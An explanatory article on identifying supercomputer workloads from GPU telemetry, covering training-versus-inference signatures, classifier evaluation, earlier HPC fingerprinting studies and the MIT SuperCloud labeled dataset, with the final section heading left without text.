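# Identifying Supercomputer Jobs from GPU Telemetry with Machine Learning

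## What GPU telemetry records and why anyone classifies it

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks and many scientific simulations. Data-center GPUs have sensors and counters that measure how busy the chip is, how much memory a program uses, how much power the board draws and how hot it gets. These readings are called GPU telemetry. Workload classification means using them to infer what kind of program a GPU is running, such as neural network training, a chatbot answering questions, a weather simulation or a cryptocurrency miner, without looking at the program's code or data. Researchers record telemetry from many programs of known types, fit a statistical model to the recordings, and use the model to classify unknown programs.

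Supercomputer operators want to identify jobs from GPU telemetry so they can use expensive hardware well. People who work on rules for advanced AI want to use the same data to check whether somebody's chips are training a large model.

### One job, from submission to telemetry

To run a program on a shared supercomputer, a user submits a job. A job is one program run together with a request for resources, such as one GPU for at most two hours. The scheduler, the software that allocates the machine's resources among users, keeps the job in a queue until a server (a node) has a free GPU, and then starts it there.

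*The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) describes how GPU readings are collected on TX-GAIA, an MIT cluster whose GPU nodes each hold two NVIDIA V100s. Before every job, the cluster's scheduler, Slurm, runs a short script called the prolog, which starts a recorder. Every 100 milliseconds, the recorder reads each of the job's GPUs and writes a line to the node's own disk, which avoids load on the shared file system. When the job ends, a second script, the epilog, stops the recorder, and the file goes to central storage.

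The command-line tool nvidia-smi, which is built on the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), records the telemetry. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* lists utilization, memory, temperature, power, clock speeds and running processes among the data a program can query. Its intended audience is developers of monitoring, diagnostic and administration tools, and does not include regulators.

The rows below show what parts of such a file might look like for a job that trains an image classifier. The numbers are made up for illustration.

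| Seconds since start | GPU utilization (%) | Memory utilization (%) | Memory used (MiB) | Power (W) | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 41 | 33 |
| 25.0 | 6 | 1 | 1,420 | 62 | 35 |
| 90.0 | 97 | 58 | 21,600 | 236 | 54 |
| 90.1 | 97 | 58 | 21,600 | 243 | 54 |
| 300.0 | 18 | 6 | 21,600 | 88 | 61 |
| 302.0 | 96 | 57 | 21,600 | 239 | 60 |

At 25 seconds the program is still loading its libraries and data. By 90 seconds it is training the model. At 300 seconds the program pauses training to save a copy of the model to disk. Power drops at once, memory stays full, and the temperature barely changes because metal cools slowly.

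The two utilization columns measure shares of time, which makes them easy to misread. NVIDIA's reference entry for both, *nvmlUtilization_t*, defines GPU utilization as the percentage of the last sample period during which at least one kernel (a piece of GPU code) was running. So 97 percent does not mean that 97 percent of the chip was in use, and a small kernel that runs without a break scores 100. Memory utilization is the percentage of the period during which the GPU was reading or writing its memory. Samsi and colleagues describe it as the percentage of memory utilized, which could be confused with the column beside it. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a full second, depending on the product, which is why the rows at 90.0 and 90.1 seconds show the same utilization.

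The tool has no link to the scheduler, and the two GPUs in a TX-GAIA node may serve different users at the same time, so Samsi and colleagues had to attach the job number and node name to each recording afterwards. The readings from one GPU during one job form a series, so a job on eight GPUs yields eight series. About 85 percent of jobs on TX-GAIA used a single GPU, and the median job ran for around four minutes, which gives 2,400 rows at ten readings a second.

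### Why training and inference load a GPU differently

A neural network is mostly a long chain of matrix multiplications, and its weights are the numbers in those matrices. In a forward pass, the GPU multiplies an input through each layer in turn to produce an output. Inference, the use of a trained model, consists only of forward passes.

Training adds two steps, the backward pass and the optimizer update. After the forward pass, the program compares the output with the desired one and computes an error. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes each weight's gradient, which is how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the error. The optimizer update shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The cycle then repeats with the next batch of examples, often hundreds of thousands of times.

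The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its input X by its weights W to get Y = XW. In the backward pass, the GPU computes two products of the same size. One combines X with the error signal from the layer above to give the gradient of W, and the other combines W with that signal to give the error signal for the layer below. For a language model with N weights, this comes to roughly 2N operations per token (a short piece of text) in the forward pass and 4N in the backward pass. Training uses both passes, for a total of 6N, while inference uses only the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue from this ratio in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training takes three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, and that nobody can remove the difference without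 giving up the weight updates.

Telemetry records power over time but doesn't count tokens. A GPU running inference may process three times as many tokens as one in training while drawing just as much power, so the power readings don't directly show this difference. Training and inference differ more visibly in their memory use and in how their load varies over time. Training has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. It also stores a gradient for every weight and, with the common Adam optimizer, two running averages per weight. Inference can discard most intermediate results immediately, although a chatbot does keep a cache of the conversation so far. Training repeats the same step on data prepared in advance, so its load tends to be high and regular, while the load from inference depends on when users send requests. When a language model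 generates text one token at a time for a few users, the GPU also spends much of its time fetching weights from memory and does little arithmetic with each.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, expected the largest training runs of that year to stand out by their fairly constant use of tens of thousands of chips, regular patterns of communication between those chips, and little traffic with the outside internet. These are tendencies, so a fixed limit on any single reading would misclassify some jobs. An inference service with a long queue of requests also keeps its chips fully busy, and a badly written training program leaves them idle at times while it waits for data.

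### Fitting a classifier and scoring it

A classifier is a program that learns such distinctions from examples. Each example needs a label giving the true answer, and the most reliable way to get one is to run the job oneself. Researchers then cut each series into windows of, say, 30 seconds and compute a few features from each, such as the average power, how much it varied, and how strongly the pattern repeated. Rahman and Tajdari start from nine NVML readings taken once a second: the five in the table above, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the server. They fit a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the features. The combined votes of their 400 trees serve as an estimate of the probability that the window shows training.

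To test the classifier, researchers hold back some of the examples and fit it on the rest, which are called training data whether or not the jobs in them trained a model. Rahman and Tajdari's windows last 30 seconds and start every 15, so each shares half its readings with the next. Assigning windows at random would fill the test set with near-copies of the training examples, and a classifier that had merely memorized those examples would score very well. A grouped split prevents this by keeping related recordings on the same side. Rahman and Tajdari keep all windows from a run together, and they fit and test the classifier five times, holding back different runs each time.

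Suppose the test contains 1,000 jobs, of which 200 really trained a model, and the classifier answers as follows.

| | Flagged as training | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training jobs | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Other jobs | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Accuracy is the share of all jobs that the classifier got right, (180 + 760) / 1,000, or 94 percent. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of training jobs (the first row) that it flagged, 180 / 200, or 90 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of other jobs (the second row) that it wrongly flagged, 40 / 800, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, 180 / 220, or about 82 percent. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.86 for the training class and 0.96 for the other class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.91, so it gives the small class as much weight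 as the large one.

That last property is useful because a poor classifier can still have high accuracy. On these jobs, a classifier that never flags anything would have 80 percent accuracy, but its detection rate would be zero and its macro-F1 would be 0.44.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on the mix of jobs. On a cluster where only 100 of 10,000 jobs are training, the same classifier, with its 90 percent detection rate and 5 percent false-positive rate, would flag 90 of the training jobs and 495 of the others, so about 85 percent of its alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high in practice, since each false alarm could lead to a report to a regulator.

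Users of the classifier can choose the probability at which it flags a job as training. A threshold of 0.3 catches more training than one of 0.8 but raises more false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to choose the low threshold, and a cloud company that does not want to bother its customers to choose the high one.

### What operators want from it

Classifying jobs can help cluster operators reduce waste. On TX-GAIA, the median single-GPU job had a GPU utilization of 23 percent. Half of the two-GPU jobs had close to zero utilization, possibly because users had reserved a whole node for debugging or experimenting. An operator who knows what kind of job is running can advise the user, move the job to cheaper hardware or schedule it better. MIT adds in its announcement of the TX-GAIA data that a mismatch between the expected and observed type of work could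 point to failing hardware, slow data access or unauthorized use. Samsi and colleagues give cryptocurrency mining and password cracking as examples of misuse.

These aims led to a public competition, the Datacenter Challenge. *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (Gadepally, Angelides and colleagues, 2022) presents it as a way to cut energy use, improve scheduling and identify policy violations. The organizers asked for classifiers that identify the type of job with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that they often collect this kind of data already, to understand what customers run and to tune their services. Providers normally cannot look at a customer's code, so the readings are their best evidence of what the customer is running.

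Classification mistakes have minor consequences. A job ends up on the wrong machine, or a staff member sends an unnecessary email.

### What verifiers want from it

The second purpose comes from proposals to regulate the training of the most powerful models. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Such a rule works only if someone can tell when training takes place. Heim and colleagues explain that the number of chips and the hours they ran set an upper limit on how much computing a customer could have done. Classification would have to distinguish between one enormous training run, several small ones and the operation of a chatbot, since each could account for the same hours.

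In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) describes a Verifier, such as a government or an international body, that wants to know whether the rules on training are being followed, and a Prover that owns the chips and wants to show that it complies. Shavit assumes that the Prover may gain from breaking the rules and will do so whenever it can still appear compliant. He proposes checking model weights rather than classifying telemetry. The chips would store occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory, and inspectors would later check these against the owner's training records.

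That requires access to very sensitive material. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use an agreement between the United States and China as their example, and note that the code of an advanced model could be among a government's best-kept secrets. Telemetry appeals to a verifier mainly because states would much more easily accept a method that needs only power draw, network traffic and utilization. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such a method would work against a determined state, which could perhaps make its training look like inference by running it 20 percent slower.

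Even a classifier that never erred could do only part of the verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declared uses of computing, which the verifier has to check against the operator's report, from undeclared uses, which can happen in data centers the verifier knows about or in ones it doesn't. Telemetry can help with the known sites, but hidden data centers send no readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) deals with known sites and is about making sure that nobody silently repurposes large computing facilities for training.

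*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility that the line between training and inference will stop being a reliable boundary for policing AI computing, as models gain more ability from extra computing while they answer and as fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, becomes more powerful. The two kinds of work may also start to look more alike on the chip.

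Most of the data available so far comes from ordinary cluster use. By 2021 Samsi and colleagues had collected almost 90,000 series of GPU readings from everyday work on MIT's TX-GAIA cluster. Rahman and Tajdari, who wrote with regulators in mind, recorded 1,404 runs, including 421 of disguised training. The users of a university cluster had no particular reason to hide what they were doing, so classifiers trained on their jobs rest on the assumption that nobody is disguising the work. At MIT the operator also recorded the data in order to observe its users, whereas under a treaty the operator itself would be under suspicion. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the software that reads the counters is under the operator's control.

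## Repeated runs of known programs: fingerprinting before deep learning

Researchers first learned to recognize jobs by their resource use on supercomputers that ran scientific programs on ordinary processors (CPUs). Operators often didn't know which programs were running, because users compile programs themselves and may keep the compiler's default name, a.out, or start them from a script with a name like submit128.sh. A few users also ran programs for private gain. In a 2014 case, researchers mined cryptocurrency on a US National Science Foundation computer.

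Four studies show how well recognition worked. *Taxonomist* (Ates, Tuncer and colleagues, 2018) used hundreds of readings from inside each server. *An Execution Fingerprint Dictionary for HPC Application Recognition* (Jakobsche, Lachiche and colleagues, 2021; HPC stands for high-performance computing) reused those recordings but relied on a single reading. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) measured the electric current of a whole rack, in experiments from 2015 to 2017. *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* (Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021) adapted that method to one server.

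| Study | Machine | Programs | Readings | Window | Classifier | Held out | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ates and colleagues | Volta, 52 servers | 11 | 721 per server, every second | Whole run, minus 40 s at each end | Random forest | A fifth of the data at a time | 1.00 |
| Jakobsche and colleagues | Volta, a third of the runs | 11 | 1 per server, every second | Seconds 60 to 120 | Lookup table | A fifth at a time | 1.00 |
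| Copos and Peisert | Rack of 36 servers | 10 | Current of the rack, 120 times a second | 8 s | Random forest | A third at a time | 0.06 to 1.00, by program |
| Köhler and colleagues | One IBM server | 6 | Power at the wall socket, 200 times a second | 5 s | Nearest neighbor | Two of six runs | 0.98 |

The programs are mostly benchmarks, small codes that imitate the calculations of real scientific software. All of them ran on CPUs that are now more than ten years old. The IBM server also had accelerator cards, but Köhler and colleagues did not use them. The scores are therefore dated, and there is no reason to expect the same ones from GPU readings.

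### Running the same program again

Volta is a Cray supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories. Its monitoring system already collected 721 metrics per server, covering memory, processor time and network traffic. Ates and colleagues summarized each metric over the run with eleven statistics, including the mean, the standard deviation and five percentiles, which gives up to 7,931 numbers per server. For each program, they trained a separate random forest to distinguish it from all the others.

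The perfect score came from a test that the authors call unrealistic, because the training data contained every program with every input. The way the data was split may also have raised the score. The classifier labels each server separately, and every run used at least four servers. The authors mention only that the five parts of the data had the same mix of programs, so servers from one run may have ended up in both the training and test data.

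Jakobsche and colleagues found that the task needed far less data. They took their idea from Shazam, the phone app that identifies a song from a short, noisy recording by looking up its fingerprint. Their method has four steps:

1. Take one reading, the number of memory pages that hold mapped files such as the program's own code and libraries. Average it over seconds 60 to 120 of the run, separately for each server.
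2. Round the average to a fixed number of leading digits. With two digits, 1,358 becomes 1,400.
3. If the program is known, store a key consisting of the reading's name, the server's number within the job, the time interval and the rounded average. Next to the key, write the program's name and input size.
4. If the program is unknown, compute its keys in the same way, look up each one and return the program with the most matches. If no key matches, label the program as unknown.

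Part of their example dictionary, with averages rounded to two digits, looks like this. X, Y and Z are input sizes.

| Program and input | Server 0 | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT with X, Y or Z | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| MG with X, Y or Z | 6,100 | 6,100 | 6,100 | 6,100 |
| SP or BT with X, Y or Z | 7,600 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,100 |
| miniAMR with X | 7,800 | 7,800 | 7,800 | 7,800 |
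| miniAMR with Y | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

Suppose a new run averages 6,043 pages on all four servers. The averages round to 6,000 and all four keys match FT, so the method returns FT. If the averages were 6,051, it would return MG. The only setting is the number of digits kept when rounding, which Jakobsche and colleagues tuned on the training data. Keeping too few digits gives different programs the same key, as happens here with SP and BT until a third digit separates them, but if too many are kept, two runs of the same program rarely produce the same key.

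FT has the same keys for all three inputs, probably because this page count depends more on a program's code and libraries than on its input. This isn't true of every program, and miniAMR is one exception.

### New inputs and new programs

An operator wants to recognize a known program when a user runs it on new data, and to notice when a program isn't one of the known ones. Ates and colleagues handled both cases with a confidence threshold, labeling a run as unknown if fewer than 75 percent of the trees predicted the same program.

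They then removed one input of each program from the training data. The classifier still recognized most runs with the removed inputs, and rejected many of them only when the threshold rose above 0.9. When they removed a whole program instead, the classifier mostly labeled it as unknown. It did worst on BT and SP, which both solve partial differential equations and behave alike, so it tended to mistake the missing one for the other. The threshold of 0.75 gave the best average over these same two tests, so the results probably look slightly better than they would on fresh data.

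Jakobsche and colleagues ran harder versions of both tests. In one, they trained on three of the four input sizes and tested only on the fourth. In the other, they trained on ten programs and tested only on the eleventh. They concluded that their dictionary had room for improvement on both tests. They did not settle whether any reading would stay the same across inputs with a larger set of programs.

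Ates and colleagues also tested their classifier on cryptocurrency miners, a password cracker and 58,366 ordinary jobs that 28 users had run on Volta over six months. They counted "unknown" as the correct label for all of these, and the score was almost perfect. This is a useful check that the classifier doesn't force unfamiliar programs into known classes, but a classifier that labeled everything "unknown" would also have passed. The miners also got the same label as the ordinary jobs, so an operator who wants an alarm for miners would have to train the classifier on miners or on nearly every legitimate program. Later research on open-set classification, including work on power profiles from the Summit supercomputer, addresses the problem of unknown programs more directly.

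### Power readings, and several programs at once

Power is attractive because an operator can measure it without installing anything on the servers. In *Power Signatures of High-Performance Computing Workloads* (2014), Combs, Nazor and colleagues recorded 255 power traces from 13 programs on four small computers, taking one reading per second. They reduced each trace to a few statistics, such as its maximum and median relative to its minimum, and a classifier identified the right program more than 85 percent of the time. Traces of the same program were more alike on one machine than across machines. When Ates and colleagues tried this method on Volta, it had an F-score of 0.93, compared with 1.00 for their own method. They judged power alone insufficient for a diverse set of programs.

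Copos and Peisert had even less information, because one sensor measured the current of all 36 servers in a rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They ran twelve benchmarks 50 times each, always with the same input, and dropped two whose runs were too short. They cut the recordings into two-second windows, computed features of the current's level and rhythm, and classified four consecutive windows at a time.

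With only one program running on the rack, F-scores varied widely by program. Three heavy programs, AMG, GTC and MINIFE, had perfect scores, and BT, LU and SP scored between 0.89 and 0.95, but IS scored 0.28 and CG 0.06. CG and EP have no distinct current pattern, so the classifier often mistook one for the other. It also labeled windows from most other programs as IS. The unweighted average of the ten F-scores is 0.73.

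Köhler and colleagues did much better with six benchmarks on one server, including CG, EP and IS. Their nearest-neighbor classifier gives each new window the label of the most similar window on record. They trained it on four runs of each program and tested it on two other runs of each. The split is properly grouped, but the macro-F1 of 98 percent comes from only twelve test runs.

In that experiment, every run of a program used the same settings. In a second experiment, Köhler and colleagues used versions of the benchmarks that divide the work among separate processes, and varied how many processes ran in parallel. Macro-F1 fell to 85 percent, with the largest drops for IS and EP. Accuracy improved when they treated each degree of parallelism as its own class, which suggests that the fingerprint depends on the settings as well as the program.

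A rack in a working supercomputer usually runs several programs at once. Copos and Peisert imitated this by adding recordings together, since the currents of separate servers add up, and started each extra program at a random moment. Average accuracy fell as they added programs but stayed well above the one in eight expected from guessing. Precision fell more than recall, so false alarms became the main problem. MINIFE still had precision and recall of about 93 percent with ten other programs added, while SP became hard to identify. In the abstract, they claim up to 97 percent precision and 95 percent recall "even in noisy scenarios", but that holds only for programs heavy enough to dominate the rack's current. The summed recordings also leave out any effect the programs have on each other. Ates and colleagues note that a program with heavy network traffic can slow down its neighbors.

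A related weakness of signatures computed from a whole recording is that they cannot identify a new combination of known programs. Granados, Probst and colleagues (2016) described this problem in *Phase Recognition from Power Traces of HPC Workloads* and proposed splitting the recording into phases and matching each phase separately. Power patterns are still used for GPUs. To manage power, *Minos* (2026) groups programs by how often and how far their power draw exceeds the chip's rated limit.

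### Identifying the program from its file

An operator can also examine the executable, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. Renaming the file or running it on new input doesn't change its contents, but recompiling does. Operators have long compared files by cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. The hash changes if a single bit of the file changes, so operators can use it to find only exact copies.

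*Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (Jakobsche and Ciorba, 2024) identifies programs with fuzzy hashes, which security researchers use to spot variants of malicious software. The hashing tool cuts a file into chunks at points that depend on its content, hashes each chunk and joins the results. Files that share many chunks therefore get similar hashes, and the tool rates the similarity from 0 to 100 by counting the edits needed to turn one hash into the other.

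Jakobsche and Ciorba hashed the raw file, the readable text inside it and its list of function names. A different compiler or compiler setting changes the raw file, but the function names usually remain. Two versions of the program OpenMalaria, built with different compilers, scored 79 on function names. Function names accounted for 79 percent of the weight in the random forest that made the final decision.

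In tests on 5,333 executables from 92 programs on a cluster at the University of Basel, the method achieved a reported macro-F1 of 90 percent. Nineteen of the programs were left out of training, and the classifier correctly labeled 75 percent of their files as unknown but assigned the rest to known programs. Part of that error came from the labels, because one program, Augustus, was in two folders with differently spelled names and so counted as both known and unknown.

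*SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) tested fuzzy hashing with real users on LUMI, a European supercomputer. The software loads into each program at startup and records the program's hashes. One volunteer had run a program whose name and folder didn't identify it, but its hashes exactly matched those of a copy of ICON, a climate and weather code. Some other builds of ICON had a raw-file similarity of 0 to this program but a function-name similarity of 82. The trial had only 12 volunteers, one of whom submitted 88 percent of the 13,448 jobs and ran only standard system tools.

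Jakobsche and Ciorba's fuzzy hashing method fails when programmers strip the function names from the executable, which they routinely do to save space or hide how a program works. It also fails for Python programs, because the executable is the Python interpreter, whatever script it runs. This matters for identifying neural networks because most people train them from Python scripts. SIREN partly solves this by hashing the script and listing the packages it imports, but it cannot yet look inside containers, the sealed bundles of software in which many users run their programs.

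Identifying programs by their resource use has nearly the opposite strengths. A classifier can still recognize a program that has been renamed, stripped of its function names or written in Python. But it can fail when the program gets new input or runs with a different number of processes, as the experiments on Volta and the IBM server showed. Recompiling might also cause misidentification, since compiler settings affect how a program uses the processor. Copos and Peisert warned of this but left it for future work, and none of the four studies in the first table measured the effect.

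### A fixed list and cooperative users

These experiments showed that runs of one program tend to resemble each other more than they resemble runs of other programs, and that a very coarse signal can be enough to detect this. They relied on a short list of programs known in advance. Copos and Peisert defended this by pointing out that 10 to 50 programs account for 60 to 80 percent of the work at many supercomputing centers. The argument is reasonable for a center that mostly runs established physics and chemistry codes, but much weaker where users write and modify their own programs every day, as researchers who develop neural networks do.

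Like classifiers trained on the MIT data, these classifiers rest on the assumption that nobody is disguising the work. Copos and Peisert explicitly excluded users who try to evade detection. The miners on Volta ran in benchmark mode without any disguise, and the LUMI users had chosen to load the software that observed them.

To depend less on a list of known programs, Copos and Peisert proposed classifying programs by the kind of computation they perform. They expected this method to be less affected by changes to the source code, compiler settings or input. Neural networks suit this approach because a user who trains one many times with different data and settings is still training the same kind of network.

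## The MIT SuperCloud labeled dataset

To test whether a classifier can recognize the kind of neural network a job is training, researchers need recordings of many training jobs, labeled with the network each one trained. MIT published such recordings as a small part of the MIT SuperCloud dataset, which contains monitoring data from its TX-GAIA cluster. The rest of the dataset comes from users' everyday jobs.

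### How the team collected the data

The GPU section of TX-GAIA has 224 nodes, each with two V100 GPUs, two 20-core Intel processors and 384 GB of memory. Another 480 nodes have only CPUs. (MIT's announcement mentions nearly 900 GPUs, about twice the number Samsi and colleagues give.) nvidia-smi reads the GPUs every 100 milliseconds, and a scheduler plugin records processor use, memory and file traffic every ten seconds.

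*AI-Enabling Workloads on Large-Scale GPU-Accelerated System* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team chose both intervals by trial, as a compromise between data volume and usability. The GPU readings of just 2,149 jobs took up 42 GB. The team also learned that logging tools can slow one node of a parallel job and so delay the others.

Besides these readings, the team collected the scheduler's log, snapshots of each node every five minutes, file-system logs and measurements from building sensors. The published data exceed 2 TB. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) puts the total at over two million job traces collected over about nine months. *Short-Term Load Forecasting for AI-Data Center* (2025) dates the data to February through October 2021.

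Before publishing the data, the team deleted job names and working directories, which could have identified users. It also added a secret constant string to each job number, user name and node name, and replaced the result with a code from a cryptographic hash. Researchers can still match a job's GPU readings to its entry in the scheduler's log, because both carry the same code. But without job names, outsiders have little evidence of what a user's job computed, so the users' jobs can't serve as labeled examples.

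### 3,430 jobs in 26 classes

The labeled examples in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) come from jobs that the researchers ran themselves. They trained widely used neural networks on the cluster, using public code and training data, and labeled each job by hand. The dataset contains 3,430 jobs from ten families of networks, some of which have several variants, for a total of 26 classes.

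The paper gives job counts both in its main text and in its appendix.

| Family | What the networks process | Classes | Jobs (main text) | Jobs (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Images | 9 | 1,431 | 1,431 |
| VGG | Images | 3 | 560 | 560 |
| Inception | Images | 2 | 484 | 484 |
| ResNet | Images | 6 | 464 | 463 |
| BERT | Text | 1 | 189 | 185 |
| DistilBERT | Text | 1 | 172 | 241 |
| SchNet | Graphs, such as molecules | 1 | 39 | 39 |
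| DimeNet | Graphs | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| NNConv | Graphs | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| PNA | Graphs | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| Total | | 26 | 3,431 | 3,495 |

The main text and the appendix give different counts for ResNet, BERT and DistilBERT, and neither column adds up to 3,430. The main-text column does add up to 3,430 if its ResNet count is replaced with the appendix's 463, so its counts for BERT and DistilBERT are probably correct. Samsi and colleagues had earlier reported 6,000 labeled jobs, and Tang and colleagues don't explain why their count is lower.

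The U-Net family accounts for 42 percent of the jobs, and the four graph networks together account for 4 percent. Always predicting "U-Net" would therefore classify jobs by family with 42 percent accuracy. The imbalance is milder when the jobs are divided into 26 classes instead of families, because the U-Net jobs are split among nine variants with 148 to 165 jobs each. The largest class, Inception4, has 243 jobs, nine times as many as PNA.

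These are counts of jobs, but classifiers take time series as input, and each job has one series per GPU. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) reports 19,481 series in the labeled part, or almost six per job. Every series from a job has the same label, so a class whose jobs ran on many GPUs makes up a larger share of the data than its job count suggests. Neither paper gives the number of series per class.

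Some of the labeled jobs may come from a separate experiment on the same cluster. Frey, Li and colleagues (2022) trained six networks more than 3,400 times on 2 to 424 GPUs for *Benchmarking Resource Usage for Efficient Distributed Deep Learning*, and said they would publish the recordings as part of MIT's Datacenter Challenge. All six networks are among the 26 classes, but fewer than 900 labeled jobs belong to those six, so most of the experiment must be missing from the labeled data.

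The possible overlap matters because Frey and colleagues capped the power of some runs at 100 or 200 watts instead of 250, and slowed the GPU clock in others to as little as a tenth of its full speed. If the dataset contains these runs, jobs with the same label may draw very different amounts of power for reasons unrelated to the neural network. The number of GPUs also affected the readings. When they trained BERT on 128 GPUs instead of 2, GPU memory utilization fell from about 40 to 20 percent, while processor utilization hardly changed.

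### What a label tells an operator or a verifier

The nine U-Net classes are versions of one design in different sizes, with names like U3-32 and U5-128, where the numbers probably stand for the network's depth and width. Two of the ResNet classes, ResNet50 and ResNet50_v1.5, are even more similar to each other. The challenge's rules penalize mistaking a U-Net for the next size up as much as mistaking it for BERT.

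An operator may care about the size of a network when scheduling jobs, since it affects how much memory and time a job needs. A verifier would learn little from a label like ResNet50, because it describes the network's configuration but not its purpose or how much computing the whole run will use. A ResNet50 trained to find tumors in scans would get the same label as one trained to find tanks in satellite photos.

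### The seven challenge sets

Most classifiers need inputs of equal length, but the labeled jobs ran for different lengths of time. Tang and colleagues therefore prepared seven sets, each with one window of about 60 seconds from every series that was long enough. One set uses the first minute of each series, another uses the middle minute, and the other five use a minute from a random point, drawn anew for each set. The first minute may be the hardest to classify because programs are often still loading and preparing data then, which looks much the same for every network.

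A window consists of 540 readings, which cover 54 seconds at ten readings per second. Each reading has values from seven sensors:

- GPU utilization, in percent
- memory utilization, in percent
- free GPU memory, in MiB
- used GPU memory, in MiB
- temperature of the GPU
- temperature of the GPU's memory
- power draw, in watts

Free and used memory add up to roughly the card's 32 GB, so one largely determines the other, and the seven sensors provide about six independent readings. Nvidia-smi also recorded the width of the connection between the GPU and the server, but Samsi and colleagues found that it was the same in all jobs. The team recorded CPU readings for the labeled jobs too, but the challenge sets leave them out. At one CPU reading every ten seconds, a window would contain only about six.

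The seven sets contain between 17,719 and 18,238 windows each. Each set leaves out 6 to 9 percent of the series that Weiss and colleagues counted, presumably because those series ran for less than a minute. In every set, 80 percent of the windows are for training the classifier and 20 percent for testing it. The set of first minutes has 14,590 training windows and 3,648 test windows.

Each set comes as a file with six arrays, three for training and three for testing. The three arrays hold the readings, the class numbers and the network names. None holds job numbers, so someone who has only these files can't tell which windows came from the same job and can't make a grouped split. This affects how far the scores can be trusted.

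Researchers could use the sets separately or together. The aim was to beat the accuracy of Tang and colleagues' classifiers, the best of which reached 93 percent. A classifier could do badly on a rare network such as PNA and lose very little overall accuracy.

The two papers also give different sizes for the labeled part. Tang and colleagues put it at about 2 GB, while Weiss and colleagues put the labeled GPU readings alone at about 65 GB. The smaller figure may refer to the seven challenge sets, which together contain about 471 million values and would take up 1.9 GB at four bytes per value.

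### What the labels leave out

Every labeled job trains a neural network, so the labeled data has no examples of inference, weather or physics simulations, or cryptocurrency mining. This is a serious gap for a verifier, whose first concern is whether a job is training at all, because a classifier can't learn to distinguish training from other workloads using only examples of training.

The team knew that the labels covered a narrow range of jobs and planned to add more. Samsi and colleagues promised to add jobs that run inference on language models and jobs that use machine learning without neural networks. Tang and colleagues wanted to add scientific programs from the cluster and parts of MLPerf, a standard set of machine-learning benchmarks. Some additions had arrived by 2022, since Tang and colleagues list language models and graph networks, which Samsi and colleagues had not named among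 the labeled networks.

Samsi and colleagues say on Amazon's open data registry that they will update the data annually, but there is little sign of later updates. *Short-Term Load Forecasting for AI-Data Center* still uses the counts from Tang and colleagues' main text. *Refined Thompson Learning for Adaptive Bandits* (2026) uses labeled jobs from five model families and does not mention newer ones. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses GPU readings from March to September 2021. The cluster's own documentation, MIT SuperCloud's *Datasets*, provides the labeled part as compressed tables and refers users to the 2021 paper.

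Anyone can download the data, even without an Amazon account. The license forbids commercial use and the distribution of modified versions. A researcher who made a better split of the challenge sets could probably publish the code that creates it, but not the altered files.

The labels also predate today's large language models. Frey and colleagues trained a version of BERT with 110 million weights to fill in hidden words in text. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights and generates text one token at a time. Its weights alone would fill more than ten V100s, so training a model of that size means splitting it across many GPUs. The GPUs then spend part of their time exchanging intermediate results, in patterns that training a small network doesn't require.

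The hardware is also dated, since all labeled jobs ran on the V100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017. *Easy Multi-Precision Acceleration via Vectorization* (2026) lists the newer H100 NVL and B200 among MIT SuperCloud's GPUs. The B200 draws several times as much power as a V100 and has far more memory. If a classifier has learned typical values in watts and MiB from the labeled jobs, measurements from these newer chips would differ from its training data, even for a network included in that data.

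The labeled jobs also differ from what users of TX-GAIA typically run. Li and colleagues studied 47,120 GPU jobs that lasted at least 30 seconds, drawn from all the jobs that 191 users ran in 125 days. The median job kept the GPU's processors busy 16 percent of the time and used 2 percent of its memory bandwidth. When Frey and colleagues trained their six networks on two GPUs, nearly all the networks had processor utilization above 60 percent and memory utilization above 30 percent. Training a standard network with standard code and no interruptions keeps a GPU busy, but users often leave interactive sessions open or stop experiments early.

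Li and colleagues sorted the users' jobs into four types: mature, exploratory, development and interactive programming. These types describe how far along a user is with a project, but don't identify the neural network. To test a classifier on these jobs, someone would have to ask the users what they ran or look at their code.

### Other public recordings

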